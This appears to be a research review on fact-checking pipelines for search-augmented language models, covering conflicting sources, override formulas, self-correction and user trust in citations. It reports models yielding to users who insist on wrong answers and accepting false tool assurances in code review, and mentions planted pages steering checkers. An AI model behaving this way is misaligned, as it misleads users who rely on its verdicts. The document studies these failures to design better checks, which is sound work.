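A search often returns both the old and new versions of a fact. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 144 questions about such facts. With web search, GPT-5.4 got 70.1% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%.

For each wrong answer from the two best models, the researchers checked whether the search had found the needed information, then ran the model again with only the correct pages. If the model now answered correctly but failed again when the other pages were put back, those pages must have misled it. This was the most common kind of failure. Usmanova and colleagues had found that retrieval was the bottleneck even for a frontier model, but their search supplied only a few passages from a keyword match. With better search, choosing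 between pages becomes the harder part.

To find out which pages do the damage, Hu, Singh and colleagues gave three models fixed collections of similar size that always included the right page:

| Other pages in the collection | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and off-topic | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
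| Outdated, off-topic and unreliable | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with source addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered scores by only six to seven points, so the models can mostly pick the newest version of a fact. But choosing the newest page fails when that page addresses a slightly different question. One question was about a Grammy record that the sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea had shared until 2024. According to a newer page, Taylor Swift had the most Album of the Year wins "among artists", which is true but leaves out engineers. Similarly, a recent page giving the tower's height without its antenna could seem to correct an older page that includes it.

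With 144 questions, one answer changes a score by 0.7 points, so small differences mean little. The drop from about 70% to 34% is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also found that most errors in the original answer keys came from facts that had changed since the keys were written, so a test of fast-changing facts needs its answers checked as often as the facts themselves.

### Judges that choose a side

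Some conflicts between sources have no right answer, and the checker should report the conflict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured how often models choose a side anyway. The test used 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, and gave the judges all the evidence the annotators had collected. The instructions described the label in detail, included three examples of its use, and told the judges not to turn a conflict into a simple verdict.

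| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Chose a side on claims without enough evidence | Right on clearly supported or refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79.0% |

When the prompt only named the four labels, the judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Better instructions therefore help a great deal. Mistral had a low rate of choosing a side, but it also reported conflicts on 18% of the claims that had none.

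The judges often detected the conflict when Xu asked them, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 claims where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. This resembles the Labor Day case, where the checker's verdict contradicted its own notes. A program could run this separate check on every claim and flag firm verdicts where the judge finds material on both sides.

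Voting hides some conflicts. A panel of three older models chose a side instead of reporting a conflict on 18.7% of the claims. In about half of those cases, all three models chose a side, and in the rest, two outvoted a third that had reported the conflict. When the panel reported a conflict if any model did, the rate fell to 10.0%, but the panel's accuracy on clear claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

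Not all of these verdicts are clearly mistakes. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted", and many doctors would probably give the same verdict. Xu planned an independent human review of the labels but did not complete it.

In a second test, judges chose a side on 24% to 38% of claims, but some of the conflicts were between versions of a Wikipedia page from before and after an update. If the later version is just more up to date, as with the Eiffel Tower's height, judges are right to choose it. A newer page won't settle who designed the tower, because that dispute is about what "designed" means.

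### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer hides disagreement among its sources. FActScore and similar measures treat all the sources as one body of evidence. ConflictScore compares each claim with each document separately, labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, and calculates two numbers:

*conflict count = claims with documents on both sides ÷ all claims*

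*conflict ratio = average over claims of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)*

Suppose three documents support the claim about the tower's date and none contradict it, two support the height claim and two contradict it, and two support the design claim and three contradict it. Two of the three claims have a conflict, so the count is 0.67, and the ratio is (0 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 3, or 0.37. Lower is better for both. Changing the height claim to "330 metres since March 2022, and 324 before that" would lower both numbers, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

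With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly classified 93.5% of 2,293 test cases as having a conflict or not. The researchers inspected 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels.

They then asked three models to write short reports on contentious topics from documents that disagreed. About half of GPT-5.4-mini's claims had sources both for and against them (51.3%), and detailed instructions to acknowledge disagreement barely changed this (50.2%). But the measure may unfairly penalize reports that do acknowledge disagreement. A report containing the sentence "A found X, but B found Y" can lose points because the program splits the sentence into two claims, each of which some document contradicts.

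Telling a model about the conflicts improved its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ordinary retrieval, 86.8% with an instruction to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it could revise its answer after seeing the detected conflicts. For the other three models, revision gained only about one point over the instruction. On the questions with detected conflicts, revision corrected between 37% and 74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong.

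ConflictScore counts pages equally, so a common error can outweigh a rare correct source. In one of the spoiled answers, a model correctly said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too.

### Unreliable and planted pages

If a checker follows whatever evidence it finds, anyone who can get a page into its search results can influence its verdicts. Pages with honest mistakes can also lead it to wrong verdicts. Researchers have tested some defences against this, with mixed results.

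*Source reliability* helps when the model can see where a page comes from. In the study of fast-changing facts, showing the source addresses raised accuracy by six to nine points. This was an easy test because the unreliable pages had obviously suspicious addresses. When the researchers swapped the addresses of reliable and unreliable pages, accuracy fell by 23.6 points, so the model was relying heavily on the address and less on the page's content. A false page on a respectable site would be much harder for the model to reject.

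Asking a model to examine each page and discard the bad ones before answering helped more. With addresses visible, this raised GPT-5.4-mini from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B from 43.1% to 59.0%. It lowered GLM-4.7-Flash from 34.8% to 19.8%, so developers should test this step with the model they plan to use. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues also tried rating the trustworthiness of each page before revising answers, but accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

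*Dates* protect against pages that were accurate when written but are now out of date. They offer little protection if a page's date is misleading. Swapping the dates of old and current pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Even accurate dates can mislead, as the Grammy example shows.

*Independent origin* means counting pages that copy one another as a single source. This should help with the chewing gum question if the pages share an origin, but none of these experiments tested it. GauntletScore has such a rule, but its public test didn't cover the rule. Websites often repeat each other, so this is probably the most important missing measurement.

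### When to follow the page

A checker testing whether a citation supports its sentence should rely on the cited page, even when the page contradicts the checker's memory. A good reasoning model seems able to do this, and an entailment model is another option. A separate check can then determine whether the page is correct.

When the task is to find out what is true, research supports trusting a retrieved page over the model's memory for recent events and facts that change often, as long as the page is dated, comes from a credible source and answers the same question. Memory deserves more weight for settled facts, particularly when the search has returned only a few poor passages. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on AVeriTeC from memory than with the results of one keyword search.

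Even then, memory shouldn't decide the verdict alone, because readers can't check it. It is better used to start another search. The program can record the checker's verdict before showing it any evidence, then search for an explanation if the evidence changes that verdict. This way, the program doesn't have to decide in advance whether to trust the page or the model. If the checker's memory gives the tower's height as 330 metres and the page gives 324, the program would search for a change in the height, and it would do the same if the figures were swapped. Either search should find AP's article about the antenna, which explains both figures.

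Nobody has tested exactly this procedure, though the gains from showing models the conflicts in their sources suggest that it would help. It requires at least one extra model call per claim, plus more searches for the claims where memory and evidence disagree. If the second search shows that the conflict comes from a difference in dates or definitions, the checker can give a firm verdict and include that detail. If credible sources still disagree, the checker should report the conflict, and if the search finds nothing, it should abstain.

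## When a checker disputes the answer: keep it or change it

Suppose the answering model writes that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. The checker finds only Great Towers, which gives 324, and returns "refuted". The draft is right and the checker is wrong, but the system has no way of knowing that. It must keep the claim, change it or tell the user about the dispute, and a developer can give that decision to any of four parties:

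- The checker overrides the answer, much as the reviewing model in Microsoft's Critique produces the final report. This repairs errors that the answering model would have defended, but it also lets the checker's own mistakes into the answer.
- The answering model sees the objection and decides. It may cling to a wrong draft or give up a right one.
- A third party, either another model or a person, compares the claim with the evidence. This costs more, and another model may make the same mistake as the checker.
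- The user sees both sides. The system hides nothing, but it leaves the work to someone who may know less about the subject than either model.

### When overriding pays

Whether a system should act on the checker's objections depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the share of claims that are right before checking. The checker flags a share *s* of the wrong claims, and the system repairs a share *r* of those. The checker also flags a share *f* of the right claims, and the system damages a share *d* of those. Repairs add (1 − p)sr to accuracy and damage takes away pfd, so:

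*change in accuracy = (1 − p)sr − pfd*

In an example with invented numbers, 900 of 1,000 claims are right. The checker flags 80 of the 100 wrong claims, and the system repairs 56 of them (s = 0.8, r = 0.7). If the checker also flags 10% of the right claims and the system makes every one of them wrong (f = 0.1, d = 1), it loses 90 right claims and accuracy falls by 3.4 percentage points. If the checker flags only 5% of the right claims, the system loses 45 and accuracy rises by 1.1 points.

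Overriding raises accuracy when the share of flags that point to real errors is greater than *d ÷ (r + d)*, which is 59% in the example. The first checker falls below this threshold, with 80 of 170 flags correct (47%), and the second exceeds it, with 80 of 125 correct (64%).

A better answering model needs a more careful checker. If 99% of claims are right and the other numbers stay the same, overriding the answer helps only when the checker flags fewer than about 0.6% of the right claims. *CLFEC* (2026), a test of models that correct errors in professional Chinese writing, found that the share of needless corrections rose as errors became rarer, because the models kept searching for errors to correct.

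The formula gives equal weight to fixing a wrong claim and damaging a correct one. If changing a correct drug dose would be worse than leaving a wrong one uncorrected, a developer can give the second term a larger weight.

### A checker that overrides medical answers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured repairs and damage in such a system. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote whatever the checker rejected, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search set-ups.

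A manual review of all 606 of the checker's initial rejections found that only 284 (47%) were real errors. In another 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker had misjudged it. The remaining claims were right according to another source or followed a different version of a guideline.

Many of these rejections concerned the same claim in different runs. Grouping them leaves 59 real errors and 75 right claims that the checker had misjudged:

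| What happened to the claim | Real errors | Right claims, misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the checker accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Damaged by the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Still in dispute at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system therefore repaired 64% of the real errors and damaged 20% of the misjudged claims. At those rates, changing flagged claims improves the answers overall if at least 24% of the flags are right, so even a checker that was wrong more than half the time helped. If a weakened claim counts as damaged, the threshold rises to about 40%. A rewriting model that keeps or only softens some disputed claims does less harm than one that always substitutes the checker's version.

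Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error that the checker was still rejecting at the end. This figure excludes errors that the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong. With an adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, this result suggests that about 3% of all accepted claims were wrong, or some 450 across all the runs (95% interval 95 to 963). The correction step had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still in dispute at the end.

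Correction can also improve one quality of an answer while making another worse. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), a correction stage made answers more likely to keep their citations but damaged some valid answers.

### Asking the answering model to think again

The cheapest way to let the answering model decide is to ask it to reconsider, without giving it any new evidence. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues published a well-known paper against this, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when nobody told them whether their first answer was right, according to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

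Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers on three tests and counted repairs and damage separately. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Two of the results show why the starting accuracy matters so much:

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Change in accuracy |
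|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 381 (35.0%) | 44 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 122 (35.0%) | 159 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. It still lost accuracy because it had far more right answers to begin with. If it had started at 80% accuracy with the same rates, revision would have raised its accuracy by 2.6 points.

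The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tested five wordings on the reading test with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm. Strong encouragement to switch answers made models change more right answers to wrong ones, without correcting enough additional wrong answers to make up for it. A fact-check stage that tells the model "your answer is wrong" may therefore lower accuracy through its wording alone.

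Reconsidering works better when the model can test its answer. Stav and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check once solved. Reconsidering raised Claude's score from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. A model can't test most factual claims, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, by rereading its answer, so it needs outside evidence.

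### When the model sees the evidence

Outside evidence helps most when it is reliable. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote formal proofs about computer programs, and an automatic proof checker reported their errors. With this feedback, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. Few factual claims have a checker that strict, and even exact feedback can mislead a model if it concerns a claim the answer didn't make.

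Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, studied this problem in a small pilot. Qwen2.5-7B solved 200 school mathematics problems, and a program calculated whether each equation it could read in the solutions was true. A false equation doesn't always mean an error, because a solution may quote a mistake or mention an assumption in order to reject it. The researchers therefore compared reporting every false equation with reporting only those that a second model thought the solution was really asserting:

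| What the answering model received | Wrong answers repaired, of 76 | Right answers damaged, of 124 | Right at the end, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general request to review | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| Every false equation | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Only equations it seemed to assert | 1 | 0 | 125 |

The final scores are almost the same, so reporting them alone would hide the difference between the methods. The filter prevented damage but also blocked most of the repairs. Three further tests of 100 problems each showed the same pattern. The counts are too small to establish that the filter is safer, since zero damaged answers in 124 is compatible with a true damage rate of up to 2.9%.

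Factual answers have the same problem. If a draft says that older guidebooks give the tower's height as 324 metres, a checker that extracts "the tower is 324 metres tall" will refute a claim the draft never made. Before changing an answer, a system should check that the answer makes the disputed claim.

### Models that keep a wrong answer

An answering model may also keep its mistake even when given good evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested four open models on hard search questions that each had first answered wrongly from memory. The researchers supplied passages containing the right answer. In one condition, they also inserted the model's wrong answer into the conversation as a confident earlier reply ("The answer is…"). In another, the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

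| Model | Change after its own confident reply | Change when the user insisted |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |

All the changes are measured against the same passages without the wrong answer. Three of the four models therefore corrected themselves almost as well as if they had never made the mistake, while Nemotron often repeated it. Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% of cases after a confident reply, but in only 7.5% after a tentative one ("My best guess is…, but I'm not sure"). When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed.

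A developer can test for this weakness and, if necessary, put the question and the evidence in a new conversation without the draft. However, every earlier answer in this part of the experiment was wrong, so a model that gave in to every objection would have done very well. The experiment therefore measures whether models accept a valid correction, but not whether they resist a mistaken one.

The program should also give the model the relevant passage directly. In a smaller test with about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but the models opened a decisive page in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage into the instructions raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an unhelpful passage. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached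 its limit and returned no answer.

Repeating an objection may not help either. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that resisted outside feedback despite several chances to correct themselves. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to repeat a failed command when the transcript included it with its error message. The main cause was the command itself, which the models tended to copy. This may be why GPT-5-nano kept proposing web addresses that urlhealth had flagged. A program can remove the failed text from the conversation before prompting the model again.

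*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who challenged their answers, and found that apologies and sympathetic phrases accompanied an unchanged claim as often as a revised one. A system therefore has to compare the model's claims before and after an objection to know whether the model accepted it.

### Bringing in a third party

In the medical study, Masimov and colleagues tested a second opinion by giving GPT-5.4 the same passages as the original checker and having it judge all 606 rejected claims again. It agreed with the rejection for 234 of the 284 real errors, but for only 113 of the 235 claims rejected by mistake. If the system had changed a claim only when both models rejected it, 61% of the rejections it acted on would have been right, instead of 47%. That is high enough to justify changing the answer even in the illustrative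 case above, where every false alarm means losing a correct claim. However, 50 real errors would have stayed in the answers.

The researchers call this judge independent, but GPT-5.4 had also written the answers. The result therefore better supports letting the answering model decide in a new conversation that includes the passages than using an independent judge. The study didn't test a model from another developer, which might do better or worse. The researchers also didn't rerun the corrections with the second opinion added.

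Whoever decides whether to change the answer also needs to examine the checker's approvals. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations look for security flaws in code, with notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes were false alarms that a safety check was missing, and others were false assurances that one existed. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It recognised 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms did no harm, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

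The researchers found the same imbalance in six of seven further models they tested after settling on their hypothesis. It may carry over to fact-checking, where a wrong "refuted" would then be rechecked and a wrong "supported" would pass unnoticed. However, an important difference from checking factual claims is that with code, the model had everything it needed to test the notes.

When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat directly to check each note, it rejected false assurances nearly as often as false alarms (76% and 79%). It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so letting such a model make the final decision would lose many valid objections. A separate checking step still helped overall. Showing the model which notes the code contradicted raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new examples. A second model gained six points, which could be chance. An instruction to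 treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points in the first experiment but by only about 7 when the researchers repeated it on other code.

A third party should also be free to decide that the dispute isn't real. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) allows for this when a model's attempts at the same problem conflict. The program may repair an answer only if the judge finds one of two conflicting claims right and the other wrong. It makes no repair if the evidence is insufficient or the claims are about different things. Under this rule, the program could not change a claim about the tower's height with its antenna because of a page that gives the height without it.

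These results favour a cautious procedure, though no study has tested it as a whole. The program gives the claim and both sides' passages to a model in a new conversation and asks which version the evidence supports. It changes the text only if a passage clearly supports a replacement. If the evidence supports neither the claim nor a replacement, the program can remove the claim or mark it as unconfirmed, but should not invent a substitute.

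### What readers do with a visible dispute

Some disputes will remain, and readers are unlikely to discover them without help. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two AI search answers people preferred. Citations that contradicted the text had no significant effect on their choice, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

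An answer should never cite a page that contradicts its text without explaining the conflict. If the page is right, the system should change the sentence. If the page is outdated, the system should cite a better one. If the system can't tell which is the case, the sentence should give both versions. Deleting the citation and keeping the sentence would be the worst choice, because it removes the only sign of the conflict.

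There is some evidence that readers can use sources and contradictions to judge an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model. They relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations without contradictions made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the finding about contradictions depends on very few examples.

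Showing a disagreement may have no effect on its own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that used photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw the separate verdict from each source. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not those verdicts agreed.

| Verdicts | People who saw only the overall advice | People who also saw the separate verdicts |
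|---|---|---|
| Agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement persuaded people even though the agreement was uninformative, and seeing disagreement made no difference. The display didn't explain what a disagreement meant, which may be why people ignored it. A label such as "confirmed by three checkers" could persuade people in the same way, and would be especially misleading if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

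Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how 348 people responded to panels of AI advisers. They found that near-unanimous panels led people to rely on the advice too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were simple programs that predicted incomes, reoffending and dating choices, so participants could not look up a source to settle the matter.

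Warning readers about a disputed answer can do harm as well as good, just as changing the answer can. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. If a product shows every flag from a checker that is wrong half the time, readers will either distrust good answers or learn to ignore the flags.

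A short explanation next to the claim is therefore more promising than a coloured warning. For the tower, it could read, "330 metres, including the antenna added in March 2022. Some older pages give 324." A reader can act on that without opening either page. When the dispute is still open, the note should state what the sources disagree about and link to the passage on each side. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar interface that shows supporting and contradicting excerpts at the citation. In a laboratory study, readers learned more from the sources with this interface than with ordinary citations. The product should show such notes only for disputes that remain after a second check and could affect what the reader does.

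### A test of who should have the last word

No experiment has compared all four ways of deciding disputes on the same set of cases. Researchers could do so by collecting drafts from current models, running one checker on them and saving its flags and evidence. The checker, the answering model, a model from another developer and a group of users would then each decide every case. Experts would label every disputed claim and every changed sentence without knowing who had made each decision.

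The test needs both real errors and correct claims that the checker flagged by mistake, in the proportions that occur in use. Otherwise, a decider that always accepts the checker's objections, or always rejects them, could score highest. The researchers should report repairs, damage and abstentions separately, and give every decider the same limit on extra searches. They would need roughly 1,250 disputes per decider to distinguish one that is right on 75% of disputes from one that is right on 70%, or fewer if all the deciders judge the same cases.

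A further study should compare users who see only the final text, users who also see a plain warning, and users who see an explanation with both passages. Researchers would then ask them what they believe and whether they opened a source. If the explanation helps people accept more correct claims and reject more wrong ones, showing disputes is worth the space. If it only makes them more doubtful of everything, the system should settle as many disputes as it can before showing the answer.
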